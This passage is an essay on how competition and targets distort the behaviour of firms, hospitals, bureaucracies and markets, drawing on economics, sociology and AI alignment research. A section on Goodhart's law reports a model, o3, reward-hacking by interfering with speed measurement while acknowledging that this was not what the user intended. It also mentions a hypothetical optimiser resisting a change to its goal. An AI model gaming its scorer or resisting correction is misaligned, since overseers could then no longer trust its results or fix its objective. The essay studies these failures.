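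Both writers contrast firms with things that can be copied exactly. Gwern's example is software, which works equally well however many times it is copied. Yudkowsky's is nanodevices, molecule-sized machines that could replicate with digital accuracy for thousands of generations. He noted that exact copying can also stop evolution. If the devices' instructions are encrypted so that a single error scrambles everything, all working copies will be identical, leaving no differences for selection to act on. Computer programs therefore don't share the weak inheritance of firms, but they wouldn't necessarily evolve freely either.

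### Why there is still something left to lose

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Alexander was right about unlimited competition but wrong to see it everywhere. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he went through Alexander's cases and described how they usually turn out. Poison does not keep finding its way into coffee. Most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most people die of something other than cancer. (He made no such defence of Congress.) His next post, *Perfect Competition*, contains a short argument:

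1. Perfect competition destroys all value except what the competitors compete over.
2. Value remains.
3. So competition is imperfect.

Perfect competition means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. The price falls to the cost of making one more unit, so a seller cannot charge extra to cover anything that buyers don't pay for. Mowshowitz stressed that no real market is like this. When he searched the web for an example, the top result was farmers' markets, which he considered highly imperfect.

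Mowshowitz supported the first step by arguing that anything people value uses up resources. A system that optimizes hard for X and gives no weight to Y will take resources away from Y unless Y happens to help produce X. He also believed that human value is fragile, meaning that losing one essential part, such as consciousness, could ruin the rest.

Several readers objected that Mowshowitz had confused two kinds of profit. Perfect competition reduces economic profit to zero, but economic profit is only what people earn above their next best option. A carpenter who makes $50,000, and could make $50,000 elsewhere, has no economic profit but still has $50,000 to spend on music, children or a fan for the workshop. Mowshowitz replied that he had meant value, not profit. The distinction is fair, but the carpenter still has his income. For competition to leave nobody able to afford more than survival,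 we need another assumption, such as a supply of workers that keeps growing until wages fall to subsistence.

That assumption fits the past better than the present. In most of the world, people with higher incomes now tend to have fewer children. Groups that want large families could still eventually outnumber everyone else, as long as their children go on wanting large families too. By the formula above, a group that starts at 1% of a population and grows 1% a year faster than the rest needs about 460 years to reach half.

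The argument also leaves out time. Value could remain because competition is imperfect, or because competition has not had long enough to remove it. Mowshowitz partly granted this, writing that competition might wear everything away in a very advanced future where technology no longer changes. He called that a huge problem but a different one. His argument therefore works well against the claim that everything must become terrible soon, but it is much weaker against Alexander's forecast, which was about the limit of technological progress.

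*Perfect Competition* also describes markets that are worse for producers than the textbook case. In what Mowshowitz called super-perfect competition, firms cannot easily leave. His examples are ride-hailing companies and airlines at times in the past. Firms paid to enter these markets because they expected profits later, but too many did the same and they lost money. In ordinary perfect competition, a careful furniture maker could at least sell the business and do something else.

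People can also give up their values before any rival forces them to. Mowshowitz thought people often act badly because they expect perfect competition. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Both players expect betrayal in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A furniture maker who is convinced that careful firms are doomed may unplug the fans today, even if s is close to zero.

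### Crises and slack

Mowshowitz also argues that value survives competition because the world keeps producing shocks. A society that sacrifices everything to short-term competition neglects its children, infrastructure and norms, so it collapses when a new threat arrives, and a less depleted society takes its place.

Suppose, in the growth model, that a lean furniture maker grows 2% a year faster than a rival that keeps cash in reserve. In a crisis, the lean firm loses half of its business and the prudent one loses nothing. The lean firm needs about 35 years of faster growth to make up for one such loss, so the prudent firm grows more in the long run if crises come more often than that. But if the government rescues lean firms, so that they lose only a tenth of their business, crises would have to come more often than about every five years for the prudent firm to grow more. Mowshowitz worried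 about this temptation to protect failing organisations from collapse.

However, a crisis preserves only the practices that help people get through it. A cash reserve helps a firm in a recession, but closing on Sundays probably doesn't, and the firm may drop that custom for good during one bad year. The argument from shocks is therefore a better defence of caution than of kindness or art.

Alexander returned to slack, the first of his four brakes, in *Studies on Slack* (2020), where he argued that too much competition can make competitors weaker. He imagined a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve eyes only in three steps, each adding one part. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more food, and no part is useful without the other two. If only the fittest survive, every animal with one part dies, and eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, some animals with one part may live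 long enough to have descendants with the other two.

If the first part causes a 1% disadvantage in each generation, the growth formula implies that a thousand carriers in a population of constant size would dwindle to about seven after 500 generations. The second part has to appear before the carriers are gone. Slack from luck or a temporary abundance of food lowers the disadvantage, which gives the second part more time to appear.

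Alexander applied this to car manufacturing, noting that he was an amateur on the subject. By his account, Japan used high tariffs after the Second World War to protect car companies that could not yet match Western ones. Under that protection, Toyota developed better methods and later beat American companies in their own market. He also cited Xerox and Bell Labs, whose monopoly profits paid for inventions such as the laser printer and the transistor.

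One commenter on the essay thought that Alexander had misjudged why eyes are hard to evolve. Evolution can go in hundreds of thousands of directions at each step, and if there are 100,000 possible changes at each of three steps, the route to an eye is one of a million billion. Slack lets evolution explore these routes but does not direct it toward an eye. The same commenter thought that Japanese officials had to choose promising types of company as well as protect them. Another pointed out that a monopoly gets the credit for everything its industry invents. If it makes ten inventions a year when ten smaller companies would have made two each, it looks impressive even though the industry is producing half as many inventions as it could.

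Even if slack makes a group stronger, a member who competes less may lose, so Alexander asked how slack could last. He described a planet where a rare solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Animals with shields use 1% more energy, so unshielded animals take over between flares, although the species would be safer if all had shields. Group selection, which favors traits that benefit the whole group, is usually weak. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* says it can work only in groups of up to about five members when self-sacrifice reduces an individual's fitness by more than 10%.

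Alexander answered that groups can escape when they have rules that bind their members and also compete with other groups. The body has mechanisms to destroy cells that start to turn cancerous, companies fire people who do no work, and countries jail thieves. Groups with better rules then tend to win. One of his examples was academic tenure, which gives researchers time for projects that don't produce results within a year. A commenter replied that many universities are centuries older than tenure, and that nineteenth-century teachers won it by organising as workers. If so, people introduced the rule on purpose, and it could spread without universities having to close.

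This limits the selection claim, because competition between groups can preserve practices that competition within them would eliminate. A country might require fans in its furniture workshops and prosper because its carpenters live longer. But competition between countries favours only the rules that make countries stronger, so it does not protect values that put both workshops and countries at a disadvantage.

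### How much inefficiency survives

Economists find a great deal of waste in industry, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove everything that doesn't pay. Waste should be the first thing to go, since it costs money and hardly anybody wants to keep it. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reviews studies of how much firms and factories produce from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. Syverson had earlier found that in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. His 2012 summary, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw blades as an example of such an industry. In China and India, other researchers found average ratios above five to one.

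Some of the gap may come from how economists measure it. They usually know a plant's revenue but not the quantity it makes, so a plant that can charge high prices looks efficient. They may also miss differences in the quality of workers or equipment. But where researchers have data on physical output, the gaps are even wider.

Selection does occur in these industries. Syverson reported that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry economists have examined. Syverson also argued in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* that inefficient producers struggle more where customers can easily switch suppliers, which supports Mowshowitz's view that competition is a matter of degree.

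Care for workers can survive competition when plants differ widely in efficiency for other reasons. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and such care lowers a plant's output by 2%, a randomly chosen plant that provides it would still be more productive than a randomly chosen plant that doesn't about 48% of the time. If it lowers output by 20%, this falls to about 27%. In an industry with thousands of plants, these chance differences average out, and the share of plants that provide such care still declines. In an industry with five firms, the outcome may depend on whether the best-run firm happens to provide it.

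A firm's efficiency also changes over time. In the studies that Syverson cites, firms keep 60% to 80% of a productivity lead from one year to the next. At that rate, 8% to 33% of the lead would remain after five years. Measurement errors probably exaggerate the loss, but a firm may not closely resemble its past self, let alone pass its traits on to successors.

The lifespans of companies fit this picture. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of them disappeared within a decade or so of being listed, and the annual risk of disappearing was roughly the same for young and old companies. If some companies were permanently fitter than others, the weaker ones would tend to go first and the risk would fall with age. Perhaps fitness does not last, or old companies become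 rigid and lose what they gained. The study also found hints that a few companies live much longer than a constant risk would predict.

A company can disappear without failing. Of the exits that Daepp and colleagues counted, 45.1% were mergers and acquisitions, 4.5% were bankruptcies and 3.5% were liquidations. An acquisition may destroy the smaller company's habits, spread them through the larger one, or change very little.

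If companies have a half-life of ten years, only about 4% would last the 46 years that selection takes to remove a value that puts them at a 20% disadvantage. At a 2% disadvantage, removal takes 460 years, and practically no company would last that long. Whether a value with such a small disadvantage disappears therefore depends almost entirely on what new founders do.

There is also no clear sign that competition eliminates companies faster than it used to. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) compares yearly cohorts of more than 500,000 start-ups from 1994 onwards with figures from 1947 to 1954. Survival fell more steeply in the older figures, but those came from a different source.

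### What competition does to conduct

Productivity and lifespan are only indirect evidence about values. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues measured misconduct more directly in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study did not assign competitors at random, so the areas might have differed in other ways. Still, the risk of losing customers plausibly led facilities to pass more cars, which served drivers at the expense of everyone else who breathes the exhaust.

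Other researchers have tested in experiments whether markets make people behave less morally. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants earn money by allowing a laboratory mouse to die. When people decided alone, about 46% chose €10 over the mouse's life. When a buyer and a seller bargained over it, about 72% of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yağız Özdemir disputed the explanation in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* They obtained the same basic result, but pointed out that people in the market had traded over several rounds while the others had chosen only once. After running further versions of the experiment, they concluded that repetition, not the market, had caused the decline. The original gap of 26 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how markets affect morals.

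The result of one experiment can easily depend on the details of its design, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran 45 at once. They invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received. Of those 50 teams, 45 delivered working software. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants, about 400 per design, to a competitive or a control condition. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants.

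On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). A random person from the competitive condition would behave better than a random person from the control condition about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.185, more than twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly a third of such designs. Other researchers' ratings of the designs' quality did not explain the differences. However, there was only suggestive evidence of harm in the lower-rated half of the designs and none in the higher-rated half.

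These were short experiments for small sums, and no participant could go out of business. They tested whether pressure changes how people act, so they are closer to the case of the furniture maker who unplugs the fans than to that of the one who goes bankrupt. They did not test selection, which could remove honest competitors from a market even if competition never made anyone less honest.

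## How organisations come to serve their targets

An organisation can come to serve its targets even when it has no rivals, as the public hospital did in the earlier example. Sociologists described this problem long before anyone applied the idea to machines.

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton called this process goal displacement. A bureaucracy needs officials who behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, even where following them defeats their purpose. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew on Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. Officials with nothing to gain from the decision refused him US citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the rules required.

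In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr assumed only that people find out what brings rewards and then do it, or pretend to. Unlike Merton's officials, they need not change what they value.

In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones usually kept quiet. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had received, but a clerk who wrote to ask would miss another standard, to pay claims within two days. New clerks soon learned the motto "When in doubt, pay it out!"

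The same company gave outstanding workers a 5% rise, nearly everyone else 4%, and the grossly negligent 3%. Anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. On a salary of $30,000, outstanding work was worth an extra $300 while a third absence cost at least $1,200, and the company got good attendance.

Some of Kerr's evidence is weaker. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for an examination if they judged a person legally incompetent and $125 if they didn't. Of the 598 cases that courts completed in 1993, 570 (95%) ended in a finding of incapacity. But perhaps people only bring such cases when the answer is already clear, and Kerr gave no figure for a county where the fees were equal.

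He also suspected that some employers who reward A while claiming to want B are hypocrites who wanted A all along. If so, their organisations haven't lost sight of their purpose. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994), Boettger and Greer argued more charitably that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward scheme can look foolish to someone who has only one of them in mind.

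### A teacher with two tasks

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. In most early models, the agent had a single task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several, so pay affects how agents divide their time as well as how hard they work. Their main illustration was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

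A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a teacher spends x hours a week on tested skills and y hours on untested ones. The teacher finds both kinds of teaching satisfying, which is worth 15 an hour, but gets more tired with each hour. The school adds a bonus of b for each hour on tested skills. The teacher's net reward is

(15 + b)x + 15y − ½(x² + xy + y²).

Because of the xy term, an hour on one kind of teaching makes an hour on the other more tiring. The teacher does best with x = 10 + 4b/3 and y = 10 − 2b/3. If pupils need both kinds of skill, we can measure their benefit as x × y.

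| Bonus (b) | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 112 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 108 |
| 9 | 22 | 4 | 88 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in the bonus makes the teacher work longer. A small bonus helps the pupils, because the extra hours outweigh the distortion. The benefit peaks at a bonus of 3.75, and above 7.5 the pupils would be better off with no bonus.

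Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a general rule for the best bonus, counting the agent's effort as a cost. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, it is

value of an extra hour on the measured task − s × value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task,

where s is the number of hours that the unmeasured task loses for each hour that the measured one gains. In the example, s is ½. If an hour of untested teaching is worth more than twice as much as an hour of tested teaching, the best bonus is negative.

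If the agent cares only about total hours worked, and not how they are split between tasks, even a tiny bonus for the measured task draws every hour to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in this case pays a fixed wage, provided that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. They used the result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder who hurried might take less care over details, and care is much harder to specify in a contract.

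### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that pursues only its objective. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the agent's designers can include only some of them in its objective. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum level. The agent changes the world step by step to raise its score.

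"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources on something the score includes. That would raise the score, so the machine could not have settled there.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they add up the four scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can total at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and none can go below zero. The machine's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If it raises these two together, the total first rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. But the machine continues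 until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, and the total has fallen to 14.1.

This loss is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that it can be arbitrarily large under stricter conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and gains in the measured attributes must eventually stop making up for that fall. If each unit of revenue were always worth two units of well-being and took away only one, a machine that maximised revenue would never do net harm. The second condition holds if people value each additional unit of a good less, until another unit is worth almost nothing to them.

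The teacher model and the machine model share three assumptions: the measure omits something people value, measured and unmeasured things compete for a limited resource, and nothing else protects the unmeasured things strongly enough. If any of these assumptions fails, a target is much less dangerous. For instance, if spelling drills made creative writing easier to teach, a bonus for spelling would increase both. The models differ in that the teacher would still give ten hours to each kind of teaching without a bonus, while the machine gives no weight to anything outside its score.

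Designers can't put everything that matters into an objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared machine objectives with contracts between people, which economists and lawyers have long considered incomplete. Nobody can foresee every event, and some events would take too much effort to write down or be impossible for a court to verify. Two people who agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday probably don't discuss what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that mistakes in machine objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

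*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a series of proxies in machine learning, of which the objective is only one. The task that engineers choose stands in for a real problem, and the test data stand in for the conditions in which people will use the system.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to a broader idea, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern expressed in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

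David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Hospital ratings can illustrate all of them:

- Regressional: a high score is partly luck. If a hospital's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally, a hospital that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Cutting a wait from ten hours to four probably helps a patient, but a four-minute visit would leave no time for an examination.
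- Causal: the measure accompanies the goal without producing it. Well-run hospitals may have tidy records, but tidying the records won't make a hospital well run.
- Adversarial: people with their own aims manipulate the measure, for example by recording that a patient left earlier than they did.

These mechanisms do different amounts of harm. In the regressional example, a government that sends patients to the top-rated hospital will find it worse than its rating suggested, but the patients will still get better care than average. Someone who cites Goodhart's law against a target should therefore be able to say which mechanism they mean.

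AI researchers have measured the effect directly. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a substitute for real human preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. As the optimisation went on, the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and picked the one that the imitation rated highest, the large model's score changed by roughly

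d × (α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for each imitation. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Imitations that were larger or had more training data were safer to optimise against.

By 2025, some models were exploiting flaws in the programs that scored them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this instead of the assigned task. On one task that rewarded fast code, it interfered with the measurement of the code's speed. METR found such behaviour in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended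 this behaviour, and it answered no every time. The model was more like Kerr's insurance clerks than Merton's officials, because it could identify the purpose correctly and still work toward the score.

### The four-hour limit in English hospitals

One of the best-studied public targets is the four-hour emergency target in England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a requirement later lowered to 95% (*The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research). Managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs. They also risked public embarrassment, because each NHS trust (the body that runs a group of services) received an annual rating of zero to three stars between 2001 and 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets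 improved performance in the English NHS?*).

In a longer paper of the same year, *What's Measured Is What Matters*, they wrote that the system combined targets with "an element of terror" and compared it to Soviet government. They thought it relied on assuming that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming doesn't matter. They collected evidence of gaming in emergency departments. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring their waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls.

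Even so, waits became much shorter. Bevan and Hood cited official figures showing that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The London School of Economics (LSE), where Bevan was a professor, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having no doubt that the approach worked in England. LSE was promoting Bevan's research at the time, but Timmins was crediting a system that Bevan had criticised.

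Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how the four-hour deadline affected patients. The deadline makes an unusual number of patients leave just before four hours, and they compared this spike with the smooth pattern they would otherwise expect. They estimated that the deadline shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Mortality fell by 14%, even though the extra admissions might look like a way to stop the clock. For patients with a 2% risk of dying, a fall of that size would mean about three fewer deaths per thousand.

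The extra treatment could have saved these patients, but Gruber and colleagues thought the shorter waits were the more likely cause. Deaths fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, and did not fall more in groups with larger increases in admissions. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, they cautioned that this comparison does not establish cause. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a later study of more than 5 million patients in England. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived. However, patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways that affect their survival.

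The 14% estimate would also miss some kinds of harm, such as a death at home while the nearest ambulance was queuing outside a hospital. But the study is strong evidence that a target can distort decisions and still serve the organisation's purpose. A long stay in a crowded department is bad for patients, so the hospitals were pursuing something that mattered. If managers had paid too little attention to delay before 2004, the target moved them closer to the right balance, as a small bonus does in the teacher example.

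Evidence of gaming therefore can't confirm the target claim without an independent measure of how well the organisation serves its purpose. Hospitals record deaths, but planning departments and foreign ministries have no measure as clear.

### Competition inside the organisation

Middle managers do work that is especially hard to measure. In *Immoral Mazes*, the series of posts that includes *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz argued that large hierarchies therefore become contests to impress superiors. He drew on *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall's book based on interviews with managers at American corporations. Jackall described how credit tends to move up a hierarchy and blame moves down. A manager could raise a plant's profits by postponing maintenance, win a promotion, and leave the breakdowns to a successor. Maintenance is an unmeasured task here, like creative writing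 in the teacher example.

Mowshowitz thought competition makes this worse. Many managers want each promotion, and they have invested too much in their careers to leave easily. He called this super-perfect competition, a term he also used for airlines that could not easily leave an unprofitable market. A manager who wants time with family, or who insists on reporting bad news accurately, will tend to lose to one who wants only the promotion.

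The number of levels in the hierarchy makes a large difference. Suppose that one in ten junior managers cares only about promotion, and that these managers are twice as likely as the others to get each promotion. They will make up 31% of managers promoted twice and 78% of those promoted five times. A company could end up with ruthless leaders even if nobody meant to reward ruthlessness.

Competition between companies should limit this, because office politics costs money. Restaurants face intense competition, and most have only a few layers of management. Mowshowitz accepted that competition between companies is not the problem and did not propose to reduce it. But the large productivity gaps that Syverson found suggest that companies can survive a lot of waste. There is much less evidence about mazes than about the hospital target. Jackall's interviews show how some managers saw their work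 in the 1980s, but they don't measure how much ruthlessness raises anyone's chance of promotion, so the twofold advantage above is only an assumption.

### What limits the damage, and whether machines have the same limits

Staff are often allowed to ignore a target when it makes no sense. The four-hour rule made room for this by letting 2% of patients, and later 5%, stay longer. Kerr accepted that some employees care about doing their job well whatever the rewards, though he thought an employer who benefits from this is merely lucky. A machine that fits the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell does not care about the purpose behind its target. If its designers allowed it to miss the target in 2% of cases, it would use those cases to raise its score elsewhere.

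People also fill the gaps in their instructions with social norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagined a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would need a similar ability to consult norms outside their objective. They did not want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

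Ignorance of norms is less of an obstacle now than in 2018. A modern language model can easily explain why a mover should avoid the vase. But o3's answers to METR are evidence that a system can describe what people want and then do something else. A human mover who knows the norm also expects to suffer for breaking it, whereas a machine has such a reason to comply only if its training or supervisors provide one.

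Weak incentives are another protection. An employee on a fixed wage has little reason to run down the company's equipment. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus, while franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Firms can also give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restrict what employees do with their time. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises management research after Kerr for concentrating on incentive pay and neglecting such alternatives.

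Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the same lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but not for letting other drivers merge, so it may be better to reward speed less than they could. This works only if the reward for speed competes with something else. A smaller bonus changes a teacher's behaviour because the teacher also cares about fatigue and the other kind of teaching. If a machine maximises a single score, dividing every reward by ten leaves its best action unchanged. Developers can instead stop the optimisation early or penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They would be trying to stay near the peak of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve, but they can't locate it without a better measure of what people want.

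Organisations can also change a target once its side effects become obvious. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can similarly get steady improvement from a machine, up to a point, if they keep revising its objective to include the attributes that currently matter most to them. The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources or prevent people from changing its objective, and that it changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Hospitals take months to reorganise, and anyone could see the ambulances queuing outside. A fast enough machine could pass the point where its objective stops being useful before anyone checks the results.

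## Whether a market or an organisation maximises anything

None of the thousand owners in the fish farm example wants a dirty lake, but from a distance something seems to be working to pollute it. The agency claim is that something like this is literally true of markets, states and corporations, and game theory provides one way to check it.

### What the lake maximises

In 1996, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described potential games, in which the self-interested moves of all the players climb a single function. A function P of everyone's choices is an exact potential if, whenever one player changes their choice and the others do not,

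change in that player's payoff = change in P.

Each player has a separate payoff, but P is the same for all of them. A player who improves their own payoff also raises P, even if they don't know P exists. If the players have a limited number of options, these improvements must eventually stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, because when no single move can raise P, no player can gain by moving alone.

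The fish farms are a potential game. Switching off a filter always gains its owner $299, so with k filters off,

P = 299k,

combined profit = 700,000 − 700k.

P and combined profit move in opposite directions because P leaves out the harm to the other farms. P is highest when all 1,000 filters are off, and combined profit is then zero.

The lake is a misaligned optimiser in an exact sense. It reaches the same state from any starting point. If an official switches on 100 filters overnight, their owners will switch them off again. The state that maximises P also minimises the farms' combined profit.

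However, the farm owners have no reason to oppose a change to the rules, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist a new goal because it would foresee fewer paperclips. Suppose that the council charges each unfiltered farm $999 a month, the amount of harm it does to the others. An owner who switches off a filter now loses $700, so P becomes −700k. If the council returns the money to the farms in equal shares that don't depend on their filters, P and combined profit rise and fall together. The owners undo changes to the filters, but they would vote for the charge, because they earn nothing on the dirty lake and $700 each on the clean one.

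Climbing a potential can also end on the wrong peak. Suppose the shock country has only two citizens and, as before, freedom from the shocks is worth 1 and death is worth −100. If we set P at 0 when both obey, it drops to −100 when one of them stops alone, and rises to −99 when the other stops too. Both obeying and both stopping are peaks, since P falls if either citizen changes alone. The citizens would rather both stop, but P is higher when both obey. Which peak they reach depends on where they start, and a large enough disturbance could move them permanently from one to the other.

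### Markets and committees that go in circles

Some games have no potential. Suppose a designer label wants its coats to look different from a cheap imitator's, and the imitator wants its coats to look the same. If both sell red coats, the label switches to blue. The imitator follows, the label goes back to red, and the imitator follows again. Each move benefited the firm that made it, so a potential P would have risen four times. But both firms are back where they started, so P would also have to equal its original value, which is impossible. This market therefore does not maximise anything, even though both firms in it pursue goals.

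Votes can go in circles too, as the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three members of a ministry's board must choose between a hospital, a road and a school.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Hospital | Road | School |
| Ben | Road | School | Hospital |
| Cleo | School | Hospital | Road |

Ada and Cleo prefer the hospital to the road, Ada and Ben prefer the road to the school, and Ben and Cleo prefer the school to the hospital. No set of scores for the three projects fits these votes, because the hospital would have to score higher than itself. If the board had chosen the hospital and could change its decision for a small fee, a majority would pay to switch to the school, then to the road, and then back to the hospital.

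Each member is consistent, but the board is not, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. To get the hospital built, the chair first puts the road against the school. The road wins, and then loses to the hospital.

This doesn't have to happen often. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. Cycles disappear if the options lie on a scale, such as a small, medium or large budget, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle member's favourite then beats every alternative.

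The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem in general. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn the members' rankings into a consistent group ranking and meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each member ranks those two.
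- No single member's preferences always decide the result.

Many organisations drop the last condition. A minister who makes all the decisions can give a ministry one consistent ranking, provided that the staff carry it out. Members can also agree enough to avoid the problem, as shareholders may do if they all want high profits. Arrow's theorem therefore allows for organisations that act as agents, but it shows that rational members alone are not enough to make an organisation an agent.

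### Whether an economy behaves like one consumer

Markets have a similar difficulty. Economists often describe demand in a whole economy as if it came from one consumer choosing the best bundle of goods within a budget. This description can fail even in a town with two inhabitants. A farmer owns 10 sacks of wheat and wants to consume three sacks of wheat with every roll of cloth. A weaver owns 10 rolls of cloth and wants to consume three rolls of cloth with every sack of wheat. Each can sell what they own and spend the proceeds.

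| | Wheat $2, cloth $1 | Wheat $1, cloth $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer wants | 8.6 sacks, 2.9 rolls | 6 sacks, 2 rolls |
| Weaver wants | 2 sacks, 6 rolls | 2.9 sacks, 8.6 rolls |
| Town wants | 10.6 sacks, 8.9 rolls | 8.9 sacks, 10.6 rolls |
| Cost of what the town wants | $30 | $30 |
| Cost of what it wants at the other prices | $28.29 | $28.29 |

The town wants the bundle with more wheat when wheat is expensive and the bundle with more cloth when cloth is expensive, although the other bundle would cost less each time. A single consumer with fixed tastes who always liked having more would not do this, because the two choices reveal opposite preferences. The town does it even though the farmer and the weaver each behave consistently, because a higher price for wheat makes the farmer richer, and the farmer wants mostly wheat.

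Supply and demand balance in this town only when wheat and cloth cost the same. If wheat becomes slightly more expensive, the townspeople want more of it than there is. Sellers who respond to the shortage by raising the price move the town further from balance.

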